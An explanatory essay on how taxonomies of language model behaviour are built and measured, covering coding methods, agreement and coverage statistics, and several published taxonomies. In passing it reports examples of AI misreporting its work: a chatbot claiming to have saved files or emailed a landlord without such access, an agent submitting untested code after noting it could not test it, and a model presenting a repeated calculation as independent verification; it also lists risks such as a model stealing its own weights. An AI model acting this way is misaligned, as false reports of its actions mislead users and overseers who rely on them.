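# How taxonomies of language model behaviour are built, and what they miss

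## What a behaviour taxonomy is and what coverage means

A behaviour taxonomy is a set of named and defined categories for what language models do. Language models are the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind "agents" that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. One taxonomy might list the ways models reason through a problem, another the ways agents fail, another the values chatbots express when they give advice. Researchers often arrange the categories in levels, with a few broad ones at the top and many narrow ones beneath. Researchers also call a category a "code", a "criterion", a "feature" or an "archetype".

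Developers use taxonomies mainly to count behaviours. They can measure how often a model invents a source or gives up early, and check whether the next version does so more or less often. But the counts include only behaviours that have a category, and the resulting table doesn't show what was left out. How much a taxonomy leaves out depends largely on how its builders developed the categories and what material they looked at.

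### Behaviours, capabilities and topics

A behaviour is a recurring, describable pattern in what a model outputs or does. For example, a single reply that flatters a user is an output, and flattery counts as a behaviour if it recurs across a chatbot's replies.

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, define behaviour formally. They treat a model as a function that takes an input and some randomness and returns an output. A behaviour is a simpler function that takes the same input and returns only a feature of the output, such as whether the text will get stuck repeating itself. They score a behaviour by mutual information, which is how much knowing its prediction reduces uncertainty about the model's output. They also penalise long descriptions, because otherwise the best description of a deterministic model would be the model itself, which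 explains nothing. The aim is a short list of patterns that predicts a lot. The score also depends on the inputs considered, so a pattern may predict much about replies to programmers but little about replies to patients.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities. It treats more of a capability as always better, because a more capable model is more likely to succeed. A propensity is a systematic tendency towards particular behaviours, and in the paper's view both too much and too little of it can do harm. The paper gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), but a model that is too reckless or too cautious can fail to choose it even if its arithmetic is good.

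Behaviours and capabilities overlap. A model that keeps dropping minus signs shows a behaviour and also lacks a capability. But a benchmark score records only how often the model was wrong, while a behaviour category records the kind of mistake. Capability tests also tend to have a correct answer. *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior*, an essay from the research group Transluce, calls behaviours "fuzzier" because they lack one. To study how a model responds to distressed users, for example, somebody has to define the behaviour and then count how often it occurs across a set of situations.

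A behaviour is something the model does, so it also differs from a topic, which is what a conversation is about. Asking which country the user lives in before answering is a behaviour, and the model can do it in a conversation about income tax or one about visas. Behaviours and topics are easy to confuse, partly because much of the software for sorting text into categories came out of work on topics.

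### Ten answers sorted twice

Researchers can build a taxonomy top-down, by fixing the categories before they examine the outputs, or bottom-up, by deriving the categories from the outputs. For example, two teams might classify the same ten answers from one chatbot. The first might take three categories from a usage policy: the model answers outright, answers with a warning, or refuses. The second might read the answers and group similar ones.

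| What the model did | Top-down category | Bottom-up category |
|---|---|---|
| Explained how to remove a stripped screw | Answers outright | Plain answer |
| Praised a business plan, then listed its costs | Answers outright | Opens with praise |
| Gave a painkiller dose and urged a visit to a doctor | Answers with a warning | Adds a caution |
| Asked which country the user lives in before discussing tax | None | Asks for a missing fact |
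| Praised a poem, then corrected its metre | Answers outright | Opens with praise |
| Explained how to bleed a radiator and warned of hot water | Answers with a warning | Adds a caution |
| Asked how old a child is before discussing a fever | None | Asks for a missing fact |
| Praised a question, then explained compound interest | Answers outright | Opens with praise |
| Reported saving a file, with no means of saving files | Answers outright | Reports an action it did not take |
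| Reported emailing a landlord, with no access to email | Answers outright | Reports an action it did not take |

The policy team places eight of the ten answers. Six of those eight fall into one category, which groups a plain explanation with a false report of an email, and the team has no particular reason to notice. The blank-page team places all ten and puts the explanation and the false report in different categories. But it has no category for refusals, because none of the ten answers was a refusal, so it can't report that the model never refused. The policy team can report this because it has a refusal category and no answers fell into it.

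Both procedures come from qualitative research, the part of social science that works with interviews and documents. Researchers there label passages of text with codes and call the full list a codebook. Coding is deductive when the codes are chosen before reading the text and inductive when they are drawn from it. *Three Approaches to Qualitative Content Analysis* (Hsieh and Shannon, 2005) illustrates the difference with two imaginary studies of dying patients. Researcher X interviews twenty hospice patients, reads each transcript "as one would read a novel", drafts codes after three or four transcripts, and adds a code whenever a passage fits none. Researcher Y starts with Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief (denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance) and looks for those. Researcher X might find a theme that is not among the five stages, such as "tying up loose ends"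 (settling money matters and finding someone to look after a pet).

Y can still find it. In Hsieh and Shannon's version of the deductive method, researchers create a new code for text that fits none of the starting codes, just as the policy team could add "asks for a missing fact" for its two leftovers. But Hsieh and Shannon warn that a researcher who starts from a theory is more likely to find evidence that supports it. A researcher who works inductively may instead miss a key category because they understand the setting too poorly. *The qualitative content analysis process*, a methods paper from the same field, recommends induction when earlier studies are absent or fragmented, and deduction for testing an existing theory in a new situation.

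The best-known inductive tradition is grounded theory, which Glaser and Strauss describe in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967) as the discovery of theory from data. Its core rule, which Glaser had already set out in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (1965), is to compare each incident, while coding it, with earlier incidents under the same code. Comparing nurses' remarks about dying patients, such as "He was so young", produced the category "social loss". The analyst stops coding for a category at "theoretical saturation", when further incidents add nothing new to it, and collects more data where the theory has gaps. Glaser acknowledged that the method is not designed to guarantee that two analysts with the same data reach the same results.

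Some builders of behaviour taxonomies explicitly borrow from this tradition. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), a study of how reasoning models differ, addresses its annotator model (a language model that proposes categories or assigns outputs to them) as an expert in "qualitative research and grounded theory" and gives it an empty taxonomy to start from. But an annotator model working through a fixed dataset cannot collect more data, so saturation can only mean that this dataset yields no new categories.

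The term "top-down" has different meanings in different fields. In their software engineering study *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) use it only for methods that expand an existing seed taxonomy. Holtzman and colleagues use it for research that moves from a model's behaviour to its internal mechanisms.

### The usual tests

Three criteria for judging a finished taxonomy recur under various names, and *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) defines them exactly. The system sorts customer feedback, so its categories are topics, but the criteria also apply to taxonomies of behaviour. Each definition uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

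- Exclusivity is how distinct the categories are from each other. Mukku and colleagues take the average similarity over all pairs of lowest-level categories, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 100.
- Exhaustivity is how much of the material the categories cover. It is the percentage of extracted text segments whose similarity to at least one category reaches 0.65.
- Granularity is how closely the categories fit. It is the average, over all segments, of the similarity to the best-matching category, again times 100.

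Exhaustivity and exclusivity conflict, because a builder can nearly always cover a little more by letting categories overlap. When Mukku and colleagues removed the step that merges duplicate concepts, average exhaustivity rose from 77.9 to 79.2, while exclusivity fell from 85.8 to 71.4.

These formulas have two problems when applied to behaviour. First, they measure exhaustivity against segments from TaxCE's own extraction stage, so the calculation omits anything that stage misses. The paper lists a check with an independent extractor as future work. Second, they rely on the similarity between a segment and a label. A complaint about a battery resembles the label "fast battery drain", but "What a wonderful plan!" probably does not much resemble "opens with praise", and a false report of an email looks just like a true one.

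A taxonomy should also give the same results in different hands. The standard measure is Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two annotators corrected for what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators sort 100 answers into two categories and agree on 80. If each uses the two categories equally often, by guessing they would both pick the first a quarter of the time and both pick the second a quarter of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the annotators achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing.

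Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one category dominates. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example, taken from earlier work, in which 95% of the utterances in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two annotators guessing at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

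### Why agreement is not completeness

Kappa measures only how far annotators agree when sorting items into categories already on the list. Two annotators using the three policy categories could agree on all ten answers in the table, for a kappa of 1, and both would file the imaginary email under "answers outright". Artstein and Poesio point out more generally that good agreement cannot ensure validity, since two observers of the same event may share the same prejudice.

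Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, ran an experiment that separates agreement from coverage. They gave eight language models the same fifteen workplace interviews on each of six themes and asked each model to write a codebook. Each model then coded the full set of 668 interviews three times with its own codebook. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several labels per item. GPT-4.1 averaged 15.0 categories per theme, with an alpha of 0.84, while DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25.0, with an alpha of 0.76. A researcher choosing between those two on agreement would pick the codebook with ten fewer categories per theme. Fewer categories do not always mean higher agreement, since Claude Fable 5 averaged 24.8 and had the highest alpha, 0.92. On one theme, GPT-4.1 divided remarks about workload into three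 categories and Claude Opus 4.8 divided them into five, which separated working hours, protected time and stress. A researcher could not tell from GPT-4.1's agreement score that those distinctions were available.

Each model in the experiment wrote only one codebook per theme, so some of the spread may be luck, and no human judged which codebook was best. Still, when human coding is the standard, skill at applying categories does not seem to guarantee skill at finding them. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites results by Jennings and colleagues on transcripts from medical education. GPT-4o, working from a human codebook, reached an average kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 generated its own codes, only 31% matched the human ones. The judges accepted another 26% as reasonable alternatives and rejected 42%.

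### Sample coverage and population coverage

A taxonomy's completeness needs its own measure, coverage, which has at least two meanings. Sample coverage is the share of examined outputs that fit some informative category. Population coverage is the share of behaviour in a stated wider population (of models, tasks, languages and users) that the categories capture.

The word "informative" is there because of residual categories, such as "other", which hold whatever fits nowhere else. The policy team's sample coverage is 80%, or eight answers out of ten. Adding "other" would raise nominal coverage to 100% without telling the team anything new. A very broad category can have the same effect, as "answers outright" does in the table. Tamme and colleagues count residual codes in their coverage figures, and caution that the figures therefore do not measure recall, the share of relevant material that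 a coder finds. Nakashima and colleagues say the more common convention is to count only items outside "other". They decline to report even that, because their datasets contain noise that should be coded as "other". A low residual share is a good sign only if the material belongs in the other categories.

Handling the residual turns carefully cannot turn sample coverage into population coverage. Mukku and colleagues apply their exhaustivity criterion to topics evidenced in the corpus, and they distinguish it from coverage of a domain. If a taxonomy fits 95% of a large, representative set of English coding transcripts, that figure does not measure how well it covers medical advice in Hindi. There, a model might misjudge how formally to address an elderly patient or switch to English for drug names, and no coding transcript would have suggested a category for either behaviour.

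The 95% figure for English coding puts only loose bounds on the taxonomy's coverage of everything a model does. If English coding makes up 30% of that whole, the taxonomy covers at least 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5%, of it. The taxonomy could cover none or all of the other 70%, so population coverage lies somewhere between 28.5% and 98.5%. More English coding transcripts will not narrow that range. Statistical estimates of unseen categories will not narrow it either, because they apply only to the population that the sample came from.

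Source dependence is the degree to which the categories would change if their builders had used different material or different annotators. It has five main sources:

- Models. Transluce's essay observes that new models frequently show tendencies that earlier ones lacked, and a taxonomy built before their release has had no chance to include them.
- Datasets. The prompts determine what a model has occasion to do. Ten harmless requests produced no refusals, and so no category for refusing.
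- Languages. TaxCE translates multilingual feedback into one language before it forms any categories, and a pattern that consists in the original wording may not survive the translation.
- Domains. Coding, medicine and casual conversation give a model different things to do and different ways to go wrong.
- Annotators. The people or annotator models that propose the categories decide which differences are worth a name, as the eight codebooks written from identical interviews illustrate.

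These sources often vary together, which makes them hard to tell apart. Tamme and colleagues had one theme in German among five in English, and it showed the lowest agreement between models, 0.66. It was also the only theme about employee engagement, so they could not tell whether the language or the subject lowered the agreement.

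## Categories fixed in advance from theory, published research and policy

Four well-documented taxonomies use categories that their builders chose before reading the model outputs. The categories come from human problem-solving, psychology textbooks, published papers about AI agents, and laws and company policies. Most of this material existed for other purposes, which still affect what the finished lists contain.

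### Four habits of reasoning

The shortest of the four lists began as an attempt to explain a puzzling training result. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many puzzles and is rewarded for correct answers. Both models were poor at the game at first, but by the end of training Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

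The researchers looked for the difference in the models' traces, the recorded text of their reasoning, and counted four behaviours there:

- Verification is checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking is dropping an approach after finding an error in it.
- Subgoal setting is breaking a problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining is reasoning from the goal towards the inputs. In the puzzle above, a solver might notice that 32 is 8 × 4 and then look for a way to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3.

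Gandhi and colleagues chose these four behaviours because each departs from the linear reasoning common in language models and because expert human problem-solvers do the same things. A mathematician, for example, checks the steps of a proof and splits a hard theorem into lemmas. They did not derive the list from the traces. They also chose behaviours that are easy to identify in text, which favours habits that show in the wording. GPT-4o-mini then annotated each trace by answering only four questions, one per behaviour, and reporting how many times each behaviour occurred.

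Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of the four behaviours. To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown puzzles in prescribed styles, then trained the models briefly on these solutions before reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen's progress when the solutions included backtracking and other listed behaviours, but stayed at roughly 30–35% when they contained only filler of the same length, so longer text alone did not help. Solutions with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

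A further experiment used mathematical web pages instead of Countdown solutions. Llama caught up with Qwen after extra training on pages rich in the four behaviours, but improved little after training on pages that mostly lacked them.

This is good evidence that the listed behaviours matter for this game, and the researchers could get it only because they had defined the behaviours before adding them to some training sets and removing them from others. But every behavioural training set included backtracking, so the Countdown experiments can't show whether verification or subgoal setting would have worked without it. They also don't show that other behaviours would not have worked. Gandhi and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and suggest drawing analogies and recognising what one already knows as possible additions. The four counts would not have recorded any useful analogies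 Qwen drew.

The list can also miss instances of a behaviour it includes. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. Gandhi and colleagues describe this as a move from explicit to implicit checking. An annotator model that looks for statements of checking would presumably count less verification, although Qwen was still rejecting wrong answers.

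Other researchers soon adjusted the list to suit their own work. *AALC* (2025), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning, replaces backward chaining with "enumeration" on the grounds that backward chaining matters less in mathematics. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) expands the list to six, with summarisation among the additions. *Your thoughts tell who you are* keeps the original four as a baseline for testing categories derived from traces. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper by model developers, assigns every step of a trace to exactly one type and adds "forward reasoning" and "other". It defines "other" as a step that only restates an earlier result, so the category doesn't cover steps that fit none of the other types. An analogy, for example, would probably be classed as forward reasoning.

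The *AALC* prompt is more open because it also asks the annotator model to look for behaviours that are not on the list, but only beneficial ones. The annotator model would therefore have nothing to report if a model repeated the same failed attempt ten times.

### From psychology textbooks to 91 subskills

Four habits cover a small part of what psychologists study as cognition. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) tried to cover nearly all of it in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, and arrived at 91 subskills in 14 domains. The entries are capabilities, such as working memory and causal reasoning, so they describe what a model can do more than how it tends to act. The paper is still useful here because it documents each stage from the textbooks to the final codebook.

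1. The researchers collected capabilities that recur in major textbooks and handbooks of cognitive psychology, neuroscience and related fields. These included perception, attention, memory, language, reasoning and decision-making.
2. Ten research assistants searched an academic database for influential theories and tests from the previous 50 years. The team used the results to refine the definitions and propose subskills.
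3. The team kept, merged or dropped each candidate according to how distinct it was, what role it played and how relevant it was to language models. It then arranged the 14 domains in three layers.
4. The team rewrote the definitions in terms of observable behaviour and added rules for annotators. One set of rules covers engineering terms. A paper about the "attention" mechanism inside a neural network, for example, does not automatically count as a paper about attention in the psychological sense.

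The three layers are primitive capabilities (perception, attention and memory), constructed ones, such as reasoning and emotion, and integrative ones, such as planning and moral reasoning. The researchers assigned each domain to a layer based on how early it develops in children and whether other capabilities depend on it. Where the two criteria conflicted, they gave more weight to dependence.

They also made changes for language models. They left out fine motor control, since a language model has no equivalent. They made cultural competence and moral reasoning separate domains, which psychologists do not always do, because models now serve people with different norms and answer questions with moral consequences.

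The adaptation to models is incomplete. Fang and colleagues say that perception in their taxonomy does not mean biological sensory transduction, yet the first perception subskill is "sensory signal transduction", which they define as turning physical input into neural activity. Their definition of adaptive communication mentions eye contact, personal space and the preferences of a "service user", which fit social work better than chatbots. An annotator has to guess what would count as either in a model's output. None of the 91 subskills is specifically about inventing a source or falsely claiming to have sent an email. An annotator could at most treat the false claim about the email as a failure of something broader, such as metacognitive monitoring (keeping track of one's own thinking).

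So far, Fang and colleagues have used the taxonomy only to sort papers, not to test models. They screened 31,505 papers from four major AI conferences between 2023 and 2025 and kept 15,934 that focused on language models. Three annotator models labelled every paper, and a fourth settled the 8,583 cases in which the first three disagreed too much. About 22% of the retained papers directly studied the meaning of language, and 21% studied reasoning. Six domains each appeared in fewer than 2% of the papers, including moral reasoning at 0.6%. All 100 papers on moral reasoning dealt with moral judgement, but only 11 dealt with carrying out a moral decision under pressure.

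That last finding shows an advantage of starting from theory. Moral action is in the taxonomy because psychologists consider it part of moral reasoning. Someone who built the categories from the papers might easily have overlooked it, because so few papers cover it.

The mapping can't reveal subskills missing from the taxonomy, though, even if many papers studied them. The annotator models had to choose from the 91 subskills, and the researchers left out labels that did not match any of these, including 196 assignments in one analysis.

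Fang and colleagues state most of the other limits themselves. They describe the domains, the layers and the relations between them as hypotheses, and say that the construction process does not validate the proposed dependencies. Their results describe only research attention at four conferences over three years. Some neighbouring domains also remain hard to separate. Two cognitive scientists independently labelled a sample of 50 papers and reached a kappa of 0.70 on the domains.

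A human-based hierarchy may not suit language models, partly because models can do well on advanced reasoning and still fail at counting, which people find easy. Fang and colleagues note this themselves and call it "ability inversion". If a model's abilities don't build on one another as a person's do, a developer relying on the layers may look for the cause of a failure in the wrong place. The researchers propose experiments that could settle this, such as checking whether training a lower-layer capability improves a higher one, but don't carry them out.

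### What researchers write about agents

Published descriptions of AI systems are a source closer to the systems themselves. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used them in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* to build Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy of what agents do while working on a task. A language model extracted 780 sentences describing agent behaviour from 35 conference papers. The team set aside seven papers for testing and dropped eight as off-topic, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers.

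The researchers built the codebook from both theory and data. They took the six main categories in the first version from CoALA, a framework that describes language agents in terms borrowed from cognitive science, such as planning, reasoning and retrieval. A language model then compared each description with the codebook and suggested either an existing category or a new one. Six of the researchers divided the suggestions among themselves and accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded each one. After several rounds, the codebook had 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 narrow "leaf" categories. For example, "submit the changes" falls under the action "executing", the sub-action "terminating" and a leaf for ending a run with a submission.

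Act-ONOMY was therefore built bottom-up from the papers, but its categories are fixed in advance for the traces it is meant to sort. The final codebook includes 158 of the descriptions as examples, about 1.3 per leaf. For theoretical reasons, the researchers kept some sub-actions that have no examples. They also kept "learning" and "reflecting" apart because CoALA gives learning a separate meaning, although the papers often use the two words interchangeably.

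A taxonomy made this way depends on what the original researchers chose to report. One source paper describes a component that "independently checks whether objectives are truly complete". That is the component's purpose, but a trace might show it approving unfinished work. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that papers may emphasise what agents are designed to do and omit low-level behaviour that is visible only in traces. People who publish a new agent have more reason to mention that it plans and reflects than that it repeatedly opened the same file. The selection of papers adds another filter, since all 35 came from leading conferences and had "analysis" or "behavior analysis" in the title or abstract.

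The researchers checked for saturation with the 116 sentences from the seven reserved papers. They found no new actions, and the only new sub-actions were minor variations on existing ones. This is encouraging for the upper levels, but the sentences came from the same kind of paper, and two of the researchers had already used 30 of them to clarify the definitions. When the team applied Act-ONOMY to 3,455 descriptions from 211 other papers, they still found new leaf categories. Neither test measures how much behaviour in actual traces the categories cover.

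The agreement figures suggest that categories drawn from papers are difficult to apply to traces. The table gives Cohen's kappa, except in the last row, which uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

| Annotators and material | Actions | Sub-actions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, 20 sentences from papers | 0.87 | 0.72 | Not reported |
| Two people, 90 quotes from traces | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
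| A person and a model, 36 quotes (range for three models) | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Three models, 10 traces | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

At the sub-action level, people agreed much less about traces than about sentences from papers, though the samples are small. A plausible explanation is that an author who writes that an agent "decomposes" a task has already interpreted the behaviour, whereas someone reading a trace has to interpret it themselves. At the leaf level, the three models agreed with each other far more than people agreed with each other or with the models. The models may share a way of reading the definitions that people do not.

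The ten broad actions work better. Gao and colleagues labelled 100 traces from each of three agents and found that "executing" made up 29.5% of the labels for SWE-Agent and 17.3% for HyperAgent, though both agents repair software. Different samples of 25 traces from one agent produced similar profiles, which were closer to each other than to those of the other agents.

A fixed list of labels can also capture a behaviour it has no category for, if the behaviour's parts are on the list and somebody looks at the order in which they occur. In one trace, SWE-Agent noted that it would be prudent to test its changes but that it could not run the necessary server, and then submitted the changes anyway. Act-ONOMY has no category for this, but the researchers noticed it from a sequence of four labels. In a further 32 traces, the agent recognised such a limit and then submitted in 4 of 16 failed runs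 and 1 of 16 successful ones. Those numbers are too small to link the behaviour firmly to failure.

### Risks compiled from laws and company policies

The last of the four taxonomies, AIR 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a clear example of categories drawn from rules. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compiled it from eight government policies in the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies of nine AI companies. They identified 314 specific risks and grouped them into 45 categories, then 16, then 4. The companion benchmark, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), gives the same counts.

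The researchers read every line of the policies, grouped related passages and reworded them as risks. They did this by hand because language models might have invented content. They call the method "bottom-up", which accurately describes how they used the policies. But they didn't use any model outputs to build the categories, so the categories are top-down for anyone sorting outputs.

The choice of documents determined much of what the taxonomy could contain. Zeng and colleagues wanted risks that companies legally prohibit, so they mostly recorded things that users must not do with a model, such as writing malware or harassing someone. They left out the policies companies use to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, as well as guidelines that discuss general problems such as hallucination (a model stating invented facts) without listing specific risks. A prohibited-use policy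 is also unlikely to cover common failures such as submitting untested code.

The total of 314 risks also depends partly on how finely the researchers divided particular subjects, so it is a poor guide to how many different things can go wrong. To cover discrimination, they combined each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as age and religion, which gave 60 risks. The same method gave 72 privacy risks. Together these account for 132 of the 314 entries, or 42%.

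Using policies made it possible to compare rules across countries and companies. "Disempowering workers", for example, appeared in none of the company policies and in only one government document, the US executive order on AI of October 2023. "Disrupting social order" appeared only in Chinese regulations and the policies of two Chinese companies. But a category can stay in a taxonomy after the rule it came from is revoked. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and "disempowering workers" is still in the benchmark's 2026 successor.

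That successor, Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), extends the list from 314 risks to 335. Its software scans 16 government and policy sources for new rules. A language model extracts clauses and either matches each one to an existing risk or proposes a new risk for a person to review. The 21 additions come from 31 clauses in seven jurisdictions and include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), autonomous cyberattacks and the use of synthetic media to manipulate elections.

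AIR 2024 is one of many AI risk taxonomies. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) cites a count of at least 74. It gives agents their own main category and points out that the major regulations came before agents were in common use. A taxonomy compiled from those regulations would have included little about agents.

### The case for and against fixing categories first

Fixed categories make comparison easier. If a researcher applies the same definitions to two models, or to one model before and after training, a change in the counts can't come from a change in the list. It can still come from a change in the test. *AIR-BENCH Live* keeps the old risks, adds 21 more and uses new prompts. On English prompts, Kimi K2's safety score fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and the added risks can explain only a small part of that drop. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 because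 a filter blocked every prompt before it reached them, so their scores don't show how the models would have behaved.

A fixed list can also include behaviour that nobody has seen yet. This matters most for rare and serious acts, such as a model stealing its own weights, because a developer would not want to wait for one to happen before creating a category for it. But a count of zero in such a category is reassuring only if the model had a chance to commit the act.

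Finally, a fixed list connects the results to something outside the sample. A company subject to a law needs to know whether its model breaks that law, and a cluster of outputs that spans three legal provisions would be little help. A psychological theory can likewise suggest what to test next, as Fang and colleagues' layers do, even if the theory is wrong about models.

The main objection is that researchers who work this way find only what somebody named beforehand. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, give a sense of how common this is. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk that each one examines:

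| What the benchmark examines | Number |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with predefined tests | 170 |
| Anticipated risks that researchers do not yet fully understand | 33 |
| Problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Failures that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

A bottom-up taxonomy is also incomplete, but with a fixed list, users may get no sign that anything is missing, just as the policy team in the earlier example had no reason to notice the imaginary email. Benchmark users often get no warning about such gaps either, since Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with an explicit statement of the risks they leave out.

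Builders can reduce the problem by letting annotators propose additions, as the Act-ONOMY software does when no sub-action or leaf fits. Regular updates also help, but what they add depends on where the builders look. *AIR-BENCH Live* discards any clause that does not mention a concrete harm such as weapons, fraud or hate speech, so it might miss a new rule about an unfamiliar kind of harm. Legislators also tend to write rules about problems that people have already noticed.

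The objection matters less when the question already names the behaviour. A fixed category is the right tool for finding out whether a model gives illegal financial advice, but a fixed list alone can't show what a model does in general.

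## Reasoning strategies clustered from model outputs: the CoT Encyclopedia

*The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the main weakness of a fixed list by deriving its categories from model outputs. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The paper argues that human intuition limits predefined lists of habits such as backtracking. Instead, a language model proposes thousands of categories, and a clustering program reduces them to a handful.

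### From 4,057 proposals to six criteria

The CoT Encyclopedia uses responses from three models with 32 billion parameters each: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B. The models answered 3,698 questions from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MATH-500 (mathematics). GPT-4o served as the annotator. The pipeline has five steps.

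1. GPT-4o reads a response and lists criteria on which reasoning can differ, each with two opposed strategies. One criterion might be "analytical perspective", with the strategies "top-down" and "bottom-up". This step produced 4,057 criteria, many of them near-duplicates.
2. A second model computes an embedding of each criterion together with its two strategies.
3. A clustering program starts with every criterion in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the closest clusters, using cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The researchers then represent each cluster by its medoid, the member with the smallest average distance to the others. They prefer a medoid to an average because the average of several embeddings has no text attached, while a medoid is a criterion that people can read.
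4. GPT-4o writes a rubric for each medoid, with definitions, typical features and short examples of both strategies.
5. GPT-4o labels every response A or B under each rubric and writes a report on how the model reasoned.

In the third step, the researchers chose the number of clusters by silhouette score. For each criterion, this score compares *a*, its average distance to the rest of its own cluster, with *b*, its average distance to the nearest other cluster:

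silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A criterion with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 scores 0.6. A high average means that the clusters are compact and far apart. Here the method gave six clusters. (The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" in the table describe how a model reasons, not how somebody built a taxonomy.)

| Criterion | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical perspective | Top-down | Bottom-up |
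| Scope of approach | Focused | Broad |
| Reasoning type | Inductive | Deductive |
| Idea development | Sequential | Parallel |
| Verification focus | Data-driven | Hypothesis-driven |
| Clarification approach | Iterative | Immediate |

Each criterion in the table represents about 676 proposals on average, so the clustering step discards a lot of detail. The silhouette score measures only distances between embeddings, not whether the proposals in a cluster describe one behaviour or several with similar wording. When the researchers tried other ways of picking a representative for each cluster, five of the six criteria stayed the same. But "clarification approach" became "computation style" under one method and "clarity on steps" under another. Those names describe rather different things, which suggests that the cluster mixes proposals about different behaviours.

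Other researchers have given this step to a reader, either a person or a model. For *TRACES* (2026), a study of when models can stop reasoning early, GPT-4o-mini gave free-form labels to 6,897 reasoning steps from two models. It used 162 distinct labels for one model and 179 for the other, and the researchers merged them by hand. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) clusters written descriptions of reasoning advantages. A reviewer model then judges the names and definitions produced by a given number of clusters, and is told not to assume that fewer is better. A reader can notice when a merger has lost a useful distinction, though different readers may well settle on different lists.

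### One physics answer through the pipeline

An appendix to the CoT Encyclopedia follows one response to a GPQA-Diamond question. The question asks how fast light travels, from an observer's point of view, in a block of glass moving towards the observer at speed *v*. The glass has refractive index *n*, and the speed of light in a vacuum is 1. The model used a formula for light in moving media and correctly derived (1 + nv)/(n + v). It then applied the rule for adding velocities in special relativity and got the same expression.

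From this response, GPT-4o proposed seven criteria, including "validation strategy" (cross-verification or a single source) and "logic application" (physics principles or mathematical manipulation). None of the seven appears by name among the final six. In the sample report, GPT-4o classed the response as "strongly evidence-driven", which seems to correspond to "data-driven" under verification focus. It wrote that the model had examined the data and relevant principles without committing to a hypothesis.

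This label fits poorly because the question contains no data. The model applied formulas it already knew, which is neither clearly data-driven nor clearly hypothesis-driven. GPT-4o also credited the model with reaching its conclusion by different methods. But the two formulas, as the model wrote them, are the same formula under two names, so the second derivation could not have exposed a mistake in the first. A developer might want to count the times a model presents a repeated calculation as an independent check, but none of the six criteria describes this behaviour.

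### No room for "neither"

GPT-4o had to choose a side even though neither fitted well. The labelling prompt asks it to note any "mixed signals" and then choose A or B, with no option for "both", "neither" or "not applicable". Every response therefore receives all six labels, so nominal coverage is 100% whatever the responses contain. For example, a one-word answer with no working would still be given a label for its verification focus.

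When every response must be put into one of two categories, the results don't distinguish responses that fit badly from those that fit well. A list of habits that can be present or absent is more informative. If a trace shows none of Gandhi and colleagues' four habits, a researcher has a reason to read it and find out what the model did instead.

The restriction begins in the first step, where GPT-4o must express every criterion as two opposed strategies. This form suits a contrast such as focused versus broad, but it is awkward for a behaviour with three common variants, or for one that a model either shows or doesn't, such as inventing a source.

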